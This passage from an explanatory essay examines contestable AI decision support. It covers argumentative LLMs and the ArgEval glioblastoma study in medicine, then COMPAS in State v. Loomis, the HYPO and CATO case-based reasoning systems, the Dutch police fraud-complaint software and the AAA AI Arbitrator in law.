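3. An ordinary program applies DF-QuAD. If the claim ends up above 0.5, the answer is "true".

One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The LLM answered that this was false, both when asked directly and after reasoning step by step. When it had to argue both sides, its supporting argument was that the works had once been controversial, which it scored at 0.85. Its opposing argument was that precise historical records were lacking, which it scored at 0.70. The resulting score for the claim was 0.75, so the answer changed to "true".

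Both arguments are weak. The supporting one does not mention Spain, and the opposing one is an admission of ignorance. But a reader can see these flaws and work out how correcting them would change the result. The published numbers fit DF-QuAD only if the claim had a base score of about 0.71, so most of its final strength came from the LLM's initial estimate rather than the arguments. A historian who lowered the supporting argument's score to 0.3 would reduce the claim's strength to about 0.42, changing the answer to "false".

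Ordinary step-by-step reasoning from an LLM offers no such guarantee, because its final answer need not follow from the steps it wrote. In an argumentative LLM, the final score follows from the arguments by arithmetic, so the graph faithfully explains that calculation. It doesn't explain why the LLM wrote those arguments or gave one of them 0.85. On three sets of claims, one adapted from medical exam questions, Freedman and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as asking the LLM directly or having it reason step by step. They claim its advantage is that people can inspect and correct the result.

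*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to clinical decisions. Several LLM-based programs argue about a case, following a template for clinical discussion. The software records the conflicts between their arguments as a graph, and a logic program then picks a coherent set of arguments to support the decision. *ArgMed-Agents* reports better accuracy than other ways of prompting an LLM. It also reports that the explanations increased users' confidence, which is an improvement only when the recommendation is right.

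An argumentative LLM builds a new graph for every claim, so it allows only local contestation. After a doctor corrects a mistake, the LLM may make the same one about the next patient.

### Shared arguments for a brain tumour

In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni present ArgEval, a system meant to make corrections carry over to later cases. It writes its arguments once for all patients, then selects those that apply to each patient. They tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

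Dejl and colleagues started with the relevant pages of four clinical guidelines, which their software split into 67 passages. An LLM listed every treatment it found in the passages, 179 in all. The researchers kept single treatments that appeared in at least three guidelines, which left nine, including surgery, two radiotherapy schedules and several drugs. An oncologist judged that the list covered the treatments doctors most often consider, along with some less relevant ones.

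For each treatment, the LLM then built a general graph. It wrote arguments for and against the treatment from the guideline passages, gave each a base score, and attached a condition specifying which patients the argument applied to. In some versions, the LLM also had a template, developed with an expert, for checking whether the patient had contraindications, whether the guidelines showed a net benefit, and whether a better alternative existed.

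The patient's details are used only from this stage on. The LLM reads the case description and fills in a list of facts, such as age and tumour grade. An ordinary program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments attached to it, and DF-QuAD scores the rest.

One of the test cases is an 85-year-old man with a glioblastoma in the thalamus, deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which measures how well a patient copes with daily life, is 90 out of 100. The general graph for surgery starts at 0.5 and contains these arguments:

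| Argument | Effect and base score | Applies if | Applies to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole tumour lengthens survival | supports, 0.8 | grade 4, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score 70 to 100 | no |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment and provides tissue for diagnosis | supports, 0.8 | grade 4, safe removal possible | no |
| Where surgery is unsafe, doctors should take a biopsy instead | attacks, 0.88 | tumour in a critical brain structure, or Karnofsky score of 49 or less | yes |
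| In elderly patients, trials show no survival advantage over biopsy | attacks, 0.7 | grade 4, aged 65 or over | yes |

Surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus, so neither supporting argument applies. The two attacking arguments have a combined strength of 1 − (0.12 × 0.3) = 0.964, so surgery scores 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.964), or about 0.02. If all four arguments had applied, they would have almost cancelled out, and surgery would have scored about 0.50. A doctor who disagrees can see that the result depends mainly on whether safe removal is possible, and can challenge that point.

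She can also challenge the list of treatments, an argument, its score or condition, or the definition of a fact. These belong to the shared part of the system, so changing one also changes the result for later patients. This is global contestation, for which Dejl and colleagues also require that the correction be able to improve performance on the other cases.

### Results of the glioblastoma test

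Dejl and colleagues invented 360 patients by combining four ages, three results of a tumour gene test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. They included sex as a distraction because it should not affect the treatment. Pairing each patient with nine treatments gave 3,240 combinations, each labelled recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended.

The ArgEval study tested eight versions of the system with each of two LLMs, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For comparison, the plain LLMs received the same guideline passages and scored each treatment directly. The main measure, the label match rate, is the share of scores that fall within the range allowed for the label.

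| System | Label match rate |
|---|---|
| Best ArgEval version (Qwen3-30B) | 0.882 |
| Plain gpt-oss-20b | 0.878 |
| Plain Qwen3-30B | 0.863 |
| Worst ArgEval version (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.443 |

The best version beat plain gpt-oss-20b by about 14 labels out of 3,240. Only two of the sixteen versions beat the plain LLM they were built on, and both used Qwen3-30B. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the results also overstates the method's performance, since a hospital would have to choose a version beforehand. The expert template, for example, improved results in some versions and worsened them in others.

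Letting the LLM choose a base score for the treatment itself had a clear effect, and versions that did so never got above 0.77. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the LLM gives a high score to a generally good treatment, which then counts in favour of giving it to patients for whom it is unsuitable. They attribute the wide spread to the shared graphs, because a defect in a general graph affects every patient to whom it applies. A correction to a general graph can likewise reach all of those patients.

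ArgEval also took little compute to run. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the more concise of the plain LLMs, because ArgEval does most of its processing before the first patient arrives. But Dejl and colleagues chose LLMs that fitted their computing budget, so the comparison does not show how ArgEval would do against the strongest models available.

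The labels came from a set of rules that an oncologist had informed and reviewed. They were therefore consistent, but the test measured agreement with those rules about patients who differed in four relevant ways. A short program containing the rules would have scored 100 per cent. Real patients have other illnesses, earlier treatments and preferences, and doctors disagree about some cases. The test also left out combined treatments, although doctors commonly give radiotherapy and chemotherapy together for this tumour.

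The scoring was lenient too. A "recommended" treatment could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1, a "maybe" from 0.25 to 0.75, and a "not recommended" treatment from 0 to 0.5. Dejl and colleagues deliberately let the ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine. But if the ranges include their endpoints, a program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label without helping the doctor choose between treatments. A second measure compares the order of the treatments with the order implied by the labels, so it is harder to satisfy this way. The best version scored 0.977 on that measure, and the plain LLMs scored 0.958 and 0.953.

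### What one corrected case changed

To test whether corrections spread, Dejl and colleagues examined how a middling version of ArgEval, with a label match of 0.801, ranked treatments for the 85-year-old man. It correctly put the shorter radiotherapy schedule first. But it scored two unsuitable treatments, surgery and the longer, stronger radiotherapy schedule, at 0.51 each, just ahead of the drug temozolomide, which was a reasonable option for him.

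ArgEval had the right arguments against surgery, but the LLM had failed to identify a tumour in the thalamus as meeting their conditions. The researchers rewrote the definitions of two facts to add this information, and the score for surgery fell to 0.02.

Four arguments supported the longer radiotherapy schedule, mostly because the man was in good general condition, and two opposed it because the shorter schedule usually suits elderly patients better. The researchers lowered the numbers assigned to the supporting arguments from around 0.9 to 0.75 each and raised those assigned to the opposing arguments from 0.85 and 0.8 to 0.97 and 0.9. All nine scores for this patient then matched their labels. Across the whole set of cases, the label match rose from 0.801 to 0.878, a gain of about 250 labels, and the ranking measure rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

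The correction about the thalamus is the more convincing of the two, because it states a medical fact that any specialist can check. The researchers gave no medical reason for changing the radiotherapy scores beyond the result they wanted. Under DF-QuAD, those changes lowered the treatment's score from about 0.515 to 0.4995. A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but it took the score below the 0.5 threshold and corrected a wrong label. Other elderly patients with scores near 0.5 could have crossed the threshold in the same way, so part of the gain may come from very small changes in score.

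The researchers also measured the gain on the same 360 cases from which they had taken the man's. Reusing his one case hardly matters, but the others were built from the same few features. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying what that meant was bound to help with many of them. Real patients have tumours in many more places, so the same correction would apply to a smaller share of them.

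The study shows that correcting the reasoning in one case can improve the recommendations in other cases without retraining the LLM. But the people making the corrections had built the system and knew the right answers. No clinicians used it, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work. A busy oncologist might not find the faulty definition, or might change something that was right.

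### Finding which weights to change

The researchers adjusted the radiotherapy scores by hand. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for software to find such adjustments. The method leaves the base scores unchanged and gives each attack and support a weight from 0 to 1. The weight represents how relevant one argument is to another, and the formula multiplies the first argument's strength by it. A user specifies the score an option should have, and the software searches for weights that produce it.

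Suppose a doctor thinks that the treatment in the worked example deserves a score of 0.7 instead of 0.55. All the weights start at 1. The treatment would score 0.9 with the attack switched off, and 0.15 with both supports switched off. Yin, Potyka and colleagues prove that adjusting the weights can produce any score between these two extremes, including 0.7. To reach 0.95, the doctor would have to add an argument or change a base score.

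The software then adjusts each weight slightly and records how much the treatment's score changes. Here the attack has the most influence, more than twice that of the stronger support. The software shifts the weights in proportion to their influence, recalculates, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Since the supports already have the maximum weight, only the attack's weight can change, and it ends up at about 0.57.

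This helps anyone working with a large graph decide which connections to examine. It does not show that the doctor is right to want 0.7. If the attacker is a dangerous drug interaction, she needs a medical reason for treating it as 57 per cent relevant. In the example from Vasileiou and colleagues, the patient's genetic profile provided such a reason. The doctor would do better to enter the reason as a new argument against the interaction. With a strength of 0.43, it would have the same effect on the score, and the next doctor could read it and disagree.

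In tests on randomly generated graphs, the method always reached its target, usually within seconds. But the target was always halfway between the lowest and highest attainable scores, so a solution was certain to exist. The tests involved no real decisions or users. Yin, Potyka and colleagues also leave to future work the problem of meeting several demands at once. A hospital would face this problem if one doctor's correction worsened the recommendation for another doctor's patient.

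### Who may edit the shared arguments

A doctor who corrects her own patient's Karnofsky score takes responsibility for a decision she is already making. If she rewrites a shared argument about surgery for the elderly, she changes the advice other doctors receive about their patients. The right to object to an argument therefore should not automatically include the right to edit it. Patients, nurses and doctors could all be free to challenge a shared argument, while a smaller group with the relevant expertise decides whether to change it.

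The drawback is that the faulty argument stays in use for months if the group meets only twice a year. A hospital could limit the harm by letting doctors override the argument immediately for their own patients and by warning other doctors while the objection is pending.

Reviewers would also need to know where an argument came from, so Vasileiou and colleagues want each one to link to its source passage. If the LLM misread a guideline, the hospital can correct the argument. If the guideline is out of date, the hospital has a medical disagreement with the body that wrote it, and editing the software would hide that disagreement. Vasileiou and colleagues say that designers still have to decide who may start a dispute, how it is resolved and when it ends. They also leave open whether corrections will spread properly through a chain of reasoning.

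It is usually easy to predict whether changing an argument's strength will raise or lower an option's score. In tree-shaped graphs like ArgEval's, strengthening a supporting argument never lowers the score. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Lowering four strong supporting arguments from around 0.9 to 0.75 barely moved the radiotherapy score, yet it helped to reverse the recommendation. Yin, Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing formulas keep rankings stable when scores change slightly. In graphs where an argument can reach an option by several routes, even the direction of the effect may be uncertain.

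After an edit, someone should rerun every stored case that meets the argument's condition, including those the software previously got right, and look closely at any near 0.5. The new version also needs testing on patients whose cases were not used to devise the correction, with labels from clinicians who did not propose it.

Related treatments also need checking, because ArgEval has a separate graph for each one. Surgeons place carmustine wafers, a form of chemotherapy, in the cavity left after they remove a tumour. When the correction cut the 85-year-old man's score for surgery from 0.51 to 0.02, his score for the wafers stayed at 0.23. The wafer score was already low, so no harm followed, but a doctor would expect the wafers to become as unsuitable as the operation they depend on.

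Guidelines change too, and one of the four used in ArgEval dates from 2014. When a new edition comes out, the developer may have the LLM regenerate the general graphs, and the new arguments may differ in wording, scores and conditions. Earlier corrections will then disappear unless someone has recorded the reasons for them and checks whether they still apply.

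## Court and police decisions, and systems that model legal argument

Courts already have a procedure for disputing and revising shared arguments, which hospitals would have to invent. Each side answers the other, the judge gives reasons, and a higher court can correct both the result and the interpretation of the law. But this procedure does little to help a defendant who can't find out what he has to answer.

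### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender with a group of similar people to estimate whether he will commit further crimes. The scores put Loomis at high risk. The judge cited them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Cane's case summary, *State v. Loomis*, describes the scores as one factor in the decision to impose the maximum sentence without probation.

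Loomis could see his scores and the answers behind them, so he could have corrected a wrong date or conviction. He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its maker treated the formula as a trade secret. He could therefore dispute the premises, but had little basis for disputing the step from them to "high risk". He argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account.

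In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with such scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court also required written warnings. They cover five points:

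- The maker does not disclose how COMPAS calculates its scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- Its developers designed it for decisions by the corrections department after sentencing.

Under these conditions, the score is unnecessary if the judge's other reasons are sufficient, and if it does change the decision, the defendant has lost because of something he could not test. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this, but neither Loomis nor an appeal court can easily check such a statement. The warnings are a general caution about the scores and don't help a judge work out whether a particular defendant's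 score is wrong.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, but she concluded in her concurrence that trial judges must set out on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool, including its strengths and weaknesses. She also thought the justices' own poor understanding of COMPAS had been a problem. They had asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

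### What a legal decision requires

A court can imprison people or take their property, so it owes them more than a method that is usually right. They need to know the case against them to answer it. The judge must hear them before deciding, because evidence can look conclusive until someone replies to it. The reasons the judge gives afterwards must be the ones that led to the decision, or anyone who appeals will be challenging reasons that didn't decide the case.

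A court must reach a decision even when the evidence leaves a question open. The burden of proof determines which side then loses. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be: beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, and more likely than not in most civil ones. The scores in a QBAF supply neither. A treatment that scores 0.55 passes a threshold of 0.5, but the score is not a probability, so this threshold is not equivalent to the civil standard. Someone would have to decide how strong a legal claim must be and what happens if it falls short.

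People in the same position should also get the same answer, so a court must either follow relevant earlier decisions or point to a difference that matters. Since judges make mistakes, the loser can usually appeal. A successful appeal may correct only that result, but if the appeal court changes how a rule is read, the new reading applies to later cases too. Changing a rule for later cases in this way is global contestation, which lawyers practised long before software existed.

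### Arguing from factors

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's HYPO, a program from the 1980s, modelled how lawyers use precedents in American trade-secret disputes. Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students the same skill. CATO describes cases using 26 factors, each a typical kind of fact that favours one side.

In an invented example, a small firm, Marlow, develops a new way of drying yeast and shows it to a larger firm, Denby, while the two are discussing a sale. The talks fail, Denby starts using the process, and Marlow sues. Two earlier cases, also invented, concern a dye and a valve.

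| Factor | Favours | Marlow v Denby | Dye case | Valve case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant took security measures | claimant | yes | yes | yes |
| Defendant knew the information was confidential | claimant | yes | yes | yes |
| Defendant promised not to disclose it | claimant | no | yes | no |
| Claimant revealed it in negotiations | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| Others could work it out from the product | defendant | yes | no | yes |
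| Claimant told outsiders | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Winner | | ? | claimant | defendant |

Marlow cites the dye case, in which the claimant won even though it had also revealed its secret in negotiations. Like Marlow, that claimant had taken security measures against a rival who knew the information was confidential.

Denby distinguishes the dye case by pointing out differences that weaken the comparison. Unlike Denby, the defendant in that case had promised not to disclose the information. A chemist could also work out Marlow's process by examining the yeast, which was not true of the dye. Denby then offers the valve case, which the defendant won, as a counterexample. It has every factor that the dye case shares with the present dispute, and one more, since others could work out the valve's design from the product.

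Marlow replies that the claimant in the valve case had told outsiders about its design, while Marlow told nobody except Denby.

HYPO produced exchanges of this kind, which *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes in three steps. One side cites a case, the other contests it, and the first side may rebut. CATO could also generate arguments about how much a difference between cases matters, because it groups factors under broader concerns. For example, a promise of secrecy and knowledge that information is confidential both show that the defendant was on notice. Marlow can therefore play down the missing promise, since Denby knew the process was confidential. Denby can argue that the chemist's analysis raises a separate concern, which is whether Marlow had much of a secret to protect.

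Neither precedent settles the dispute. Under a rule that the philosopher John Horty developed, an earlier decision constrains a new case when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. Marlow's case is weaker for the claimant than the dye case and weaker for the defendant than the valve case, so a judge could find for either side. If Marlow had told outsiders too, its position would match the losing claimant's in the valve case, and the rule would require the judge to find for Denby.

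Before a system like CATO can argue from cases, somebody must read them and decide which factors are present. People did this by hand for CATO. LLMs could do it faster, and they could also write the arguments. Li Zhang, Kevin Ashley and colleagues tested the writing in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025) by giving eight LLMs the factors of several cases and asking for an argument in HYPO's three steps. The LLMs rarely invented factors, but they often left out relevant ones. When the cases had no factors in common, most of the LLMs ignored an instruction to stop and argued from the precedent anyway. An ordinary program could catch this last failure by comparing the cases' lists of factors.

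Judging which differences matter is harder. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), Zhang, Ashley and colleagues tested LLMs using a hierarchy of factors like CATO's. The LLMs were good at listing the differences between cases, but when they had to work out which differences remained significant after taking the other factors into account, they were right only about 11 to 34 per cent of the time. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what LLMs can do now. The results still suggest that a fluent comparison of two cases is weak evidence that the LLM has found the difference that matters.

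### Fraud complaints to the Dutch police

HYPO could also vary the facts of a case to show which ones would make a difference. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis partly funded by the Dutch police, notes that Ashley saw this as a way for lawyers to learn what to ask their clients. Floris Bex, Daphne Odekerken and colleagues built software that does something similar for victims of online fraud.

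The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about web shops and private sellers who take money and send nothing. On the old web form, people often left out legally relevant facts, and analysts had to contact them. Since September 2019, software has asked for these facts while people fill in their complaints. By the time Odekerken wrote her thesis, people had used it more than 300,000 times.

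A complainant first describes what happened in her own words. The software searches her text for fixed word patterns that indicate facts, such as that she paid or that the product never came, and she corrects anything it has misread. It then applies 43 rules. The most general one follows Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud in terms of false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. More specific rules connect these legal terms to 15 facts that an ordinary person can confirm or deny. A chain of rules leading from her answers to a conclusion forms an argument. The seven possible conclusions include accepting the complaint, asking a human expert, treating the matter as a civil dispute and rejecting the complaint.

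In one of Odekerken's examples, John has paid for a bicycle, received a tracking code and waited three days. He argues that the seller has defrauded him, partly because the bicycle will probably never arrive. A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle may still come. That reply attacks one step in John's argument, which defeats the whole argument unless somebody can answer the reply. The software uses the same cautious rule as in the drug X example.

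The software stops asking questions when no further answer could change its conclusion. Odekerken calls such a conclusion stable. In a simplified version, a case counts as fraud if the buyer paid, nothing arrived, and the seller either sent a fake tracking code or gave false contact details.

| Answers so far | Could it still be fraud? | Could it still not be fraud? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
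| Nothing arrived | yes | yes | ask whether she paid |
| Nothing arrived; she did not pay | no | yes | stop |
| Nothing arrived; she paid | yes | yes | ask about the tracking code |
| Nothing arrived; she paid; the code was fake | yes | no | stop |

In the last row, the software doesn't ask for the seller's contact details because they no longer matter. While the conclusion is still open, the software identifies the questions whose answers could help settle it and asks the one with the highest priority.

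In the real system, each of the 15 facts can be true, false or unknown, which would give 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations. Excluding those that make no sense, such as receiving a fake proof of delivery for something never ordered, leaves 5,443,200. The software uses a shortcut that takes 1.7 milliseconds on average instead of checking them all. The shortcut may fail to identify a stable conclusion, in which case the complainant gets an unnecessary question, but Odekerken proves that it never labels a conclusion stable when it isn't.

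That proof covers only the facts on the list. If postal strikes were not on it, the software could stop with a stable conclusion that left out the reason John's bicycle was late. It would have missed the dialysis catheter in Henderson in the same way.

When the software advises someone not to file a complaint, it gives a reason, for example that they tried to buy from a trusted web shop. To prepare these explanations, the developers found every minimal set of answers that leads to a stable rejection. There were few enough sets for them to write a plain explanation of each, and the software shows the first one that matches. The explanation is faithful because the facts it states are enough for a rejection under the rules. But more than one set may match, so a complainant could successfully dispute the reason shown and still be rejected for another that the software didn't show.

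A complainant can also ignore the software's advice. According to the *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, people can always file a complaint, and the police process every complaint whatever the software advised. The police also asked the research organisation TNO to examine whether people could understand and use the tool, and followed its recommendations on language and design. However, complainants can't use the tool to object to a rule, such as the requirement to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date.

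The software's advice agrees with the analyst's decision on about 85 per cent of submitted complaints. The analysts usually decide without relying on the advice, so this is a fairer test than the one in the Serbian hospital, where specialists responded to plans on a screen. Some disagreements are not software errors, because the analyst decides later and may know more by then, for instance that the police have investigated the shop after earlier complaints and classified it as fraudulent. But the figure omits the most important cases, those of genuine victims who give up because the software wrongly discourages them. No analyst sees these cases, so nobody counts the mistakes. There is also no baseline for comparison. If analysts accept most submitted complaints, a system that told everyone to file would also agree with them often.

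Users rated the tool 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll shown immediately after they used it, when they could hardly have known whether its advice was right.

The same researchers built a tool for classifying suspicious web shops, one of four police applications mentioned in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). No statute lists the marks of a dishonest shop, so the tool relies on precedent, using Horty's rule. For example, analysts may have judged a shop fraudulent because it had no terms and conditions and had attracted some complaints, even though it offered a safe way to pay. A new shop with no terms, no safe payment method and many complaints is at least as suspicious in every respect, so the tool classifies it as fraudulent too. If no earlier shop settles the matter, the tool classifies the new one as undecided.

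The tool also shows the analyst what could change its recommendation. In one of Odekerken's examples, a shop seems honest because its company and tax numbers are valid, but the verdict would change if its payments went to a foreign bank account. The analyst can find out where payments go by buying something. She can also correct the information the software extracts from the website, for instance when it has mistaken another picture for a trustmark logo. She has to check every recommendation, because the police have fraudulent shops taken offline. The shop's owner, who may be innocent, takes no part in this process and has to object some other way.

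### Software that drafts the decision

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, uses AI closer to the final decision. Its "AI Arbitrator" handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The law firm Gowling WLG says the system covers arbitrations begun after 3 November 2025 and that both sides must choose it. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

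A case goes through these steps:

1. Both parties submit their claims, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
2. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
3. The human arbitrator edits the AI's account of the issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
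4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as necessary and issues it.

According to the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award. The human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting errors in the draft, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

The parties' corrections can catch some errors. A builder who claimed for delay can make sure that the AI hasn't recorded a claim for bad workmanship. But if the AI misreads a contract clause when it analyses the delay, the builder learns of it only from the award, and only if the arbitrator has kept that reasoning. Parties don't see a human arbitrator's drafts either, but an arbitrator who reasons the case through has worked on every step herself, while one who edits a finished draft may not have.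 Mistakes also matter more in arbitration than in a trial court, because American courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, and an ordinary mistake of law is generally not one of them. The AAA could reduce the risk by letting both sides comment on the issue analysis before the AI drafts anything, though this would slow the process.

Speed is much of the appeal. The AAA reports early results of awards 20 to 25 per cent faster and savings of at least 35 per cent. Akin's *International Arbitration* relays a more ambitious projection of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, or about 44 per cent faster at the midpoints. Both sets of figures come from the AAA, and neither measures whether the awards are right. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported in May that the AAA planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later that year, though it considered the tool unsuitable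 for cases with live witnesses or complex facts.

Judges who use AI on their own initiative work under looser arrangements. The judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance in December 2023, updated in 2025, that makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It recommends against using chatbots for legal research or analysis, partly because they may invent cases, but accepts that they can help with tasks such as summarising text. Judges who follow it do not generally have to disclose that they used AI. Unlike the AAA's parties, a litigant may therefore have no chance to check a chatbot's summary before the judge uses it. If the summary leaves out her best point, she may be able to tell from the judgment that the judge overlooked it, but she won't know why.

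### How well argumentation fits the law

Prajescu and Confalonieri think argumentation suits legal AI better than explanations that cite similar cases, state rules, or do both. Cases are easy to grasp, but people have to work out the principle themselves. Rules state the principle but give no answer when none of them fits. Arguments can include both cases and rules, and can also represent exceptions, burdens of proof and the exchange between two sides. Prajescu and Confalonieri think this exchange makes a decision feel fair to the loser. They add that argumentation fits European law, since the AI Act lists many judicial uses as high-risk.

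They go too far in saying that people cannot challenge the other kinds of explanation. Denby easily challenged the dye case, and the loan applicant in the career-break example could challenge a rule once she saw it. Their more persuasive point is that software built from arguments can take a challenge as input and recalculate.

One of their own examples shows how much the recalculation leaves open. A driver hits a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The pedestrian was a child who did not understand traffic rules, which answers the point about the light, and the driver was speeding, which defeats his claim that the accident was the pedestrian's fault. What remains is a chain of arguments about whether the driver was at fault:

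- The pedestrian ran out unpredictably, so the driver was not at fault.
- The driver had time to stop, so the running out does not excuse him.
- The driver reacted as well as he could, so he did not have time to stop.
- The driver was distracted, so he did not react as well as he could.

The last two arguments attack each other, because the driver is at fault if he was distracted, but nobody has shown that he is if he reacted as well as he could. Prajescu and Confalonieri use preferred semantics to award the case to the pedestrian, because the pedestrian's set of arguments is larger. But preferred semantics, as normally defined, accepts any set of arguments that defends itself and to which nothing more can be added, whatever its size. Both outcomes meet that definition, and the cautious rule that the Dutch police use gives no verdict.

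A court would settle a tie over the distraction by the burden of proof. The driver would lose if he had to prove that he was careful, and win if the pedestrian had to prove that he was careless. Software can apply either rule, but someone has to tell it which one to use, and that choice determines who wins the tie.

In another of their examples, a customer says that someone hacked his bank account, and the bank says that he carelessly shared his login details. The imagined court ranks customer protection above due diligence, so the customer's argument prevails. Ranking values is a reasonable way to decide who should bear the loss when nobody knows what happened, but it can't settle the factual question of whether anyone hacked the account. Prajescu and Confalonieri remark that this method shows from the start which party the court favours. That is more of a worry than an advantage in a system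 meant to give both sides a hearing.

Putting law into a form that software can use also takes a lot of work. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that statutes use general words and sometimes contradict themselves, and that the reasoning in a precedent is hard to capture. The Dutch police system took several years to develop, though it covered only one offence and had 43 rules. Its developers found the rules for fraud fairly easy to identify, but had trouble with counterarguments. When they extended the system to attempted fraud, in which the buyer notices in time and doesn't pay, nobody was sure whether the five-day wait should still apply. The developers had to show police experts sets of facts and ask what they would decide in each.

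The same kind of complaint arrives tens of thousands of times a year, which makes several years of work worthwhile and gives experts plenty of practice at recognising typical facts. The effort would be much harder to justify for a dispute that comes up once a decade. An LLM could reduce the work of drafting the rules, but a lawyer would still have to check them.

Some legal terms are open-textured, which means that no definition can settle every case in advance. H. L. A. Hart's well-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Trade-secret law depends on an open-textured term because it protects only owners who took "reasonable measures" to keep their information secret. If someone records "took security measures" as a factor for Marlow because it kept the drying room locked, that person has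 already made part of the judgment that Denby wants to contest. The software can help if it shows where the factor came from and lets Denby argue that a lock was not enough, but it does harm if it shows the parties only a "yes" in a table.

The most fundamental objection is that judging a case takes more than adding up its factors. Two defendants may have the same record, job and risk score, yet a judge may see that only one is sorry. A factor for remorse could record her conclusion, but not what she noticed in court. A factor's meaning can also depend on the other factors, as when a long friendship makes one betrayal worse and another easier to forgive. HYPO handled some of this by recording degrees, such as how many outsiders knew a secret, whereas CATO records only yes or no. A judge can always add an argument for something the factors missed if she can put it into words, which the law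 already requires when she gives reasons.

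## The case for tested performance and for simple models

Courts owe people reasons for their decisions, but doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They gave aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Trials and long experience showed that both drugs help.

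Doctors have also made mistakes for convincing reasons. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the chest muscles along with the breast, because they thought taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. When researchers eventually compared this operation with smaller ones, women lived just as long after the smaller ones. A decision support system built from the arguments of 1950 would have recommended the larger operation and explained its recommendation faithfully. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore want people to judge an AI system as they judge a drug, by testing whether it is accurate and whether patients do better with it.

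### Explanations that reassure

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues apply this view to the explanations that developers attach to opaque models. Developers often train a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the first, then present the simpler model's workings as the explanation. The imitation is never perfect, because a perfect one could replace the original model. A doctor given such an explanation feels that she understands the original model while its real calculation stays hidden, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a quite different explanation.

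Babic and colleagues would have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices, to find out how a device performs when its intended users operate it. This would demand more of developers, because when they wrote, the FDA had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to something already on sale, usually without any trial.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but don't help a doctor decide whether to trust it about a particular patient (reported in Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*). If a heat map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor will assume that the software recognised the kidney, when some other feature of that area may have produced the result.

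Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images, since a single pixel means nothing, whereas a doctor can judge whether "high glucose" in a health record is a sensible reason for a prediction. That is fair, but a sensible reason may not be the one that determined the output. Ghassemi would keep explanations for people who audit models for bias. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave in 2020, reports that she would rather have doctors know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it learned from a different population.

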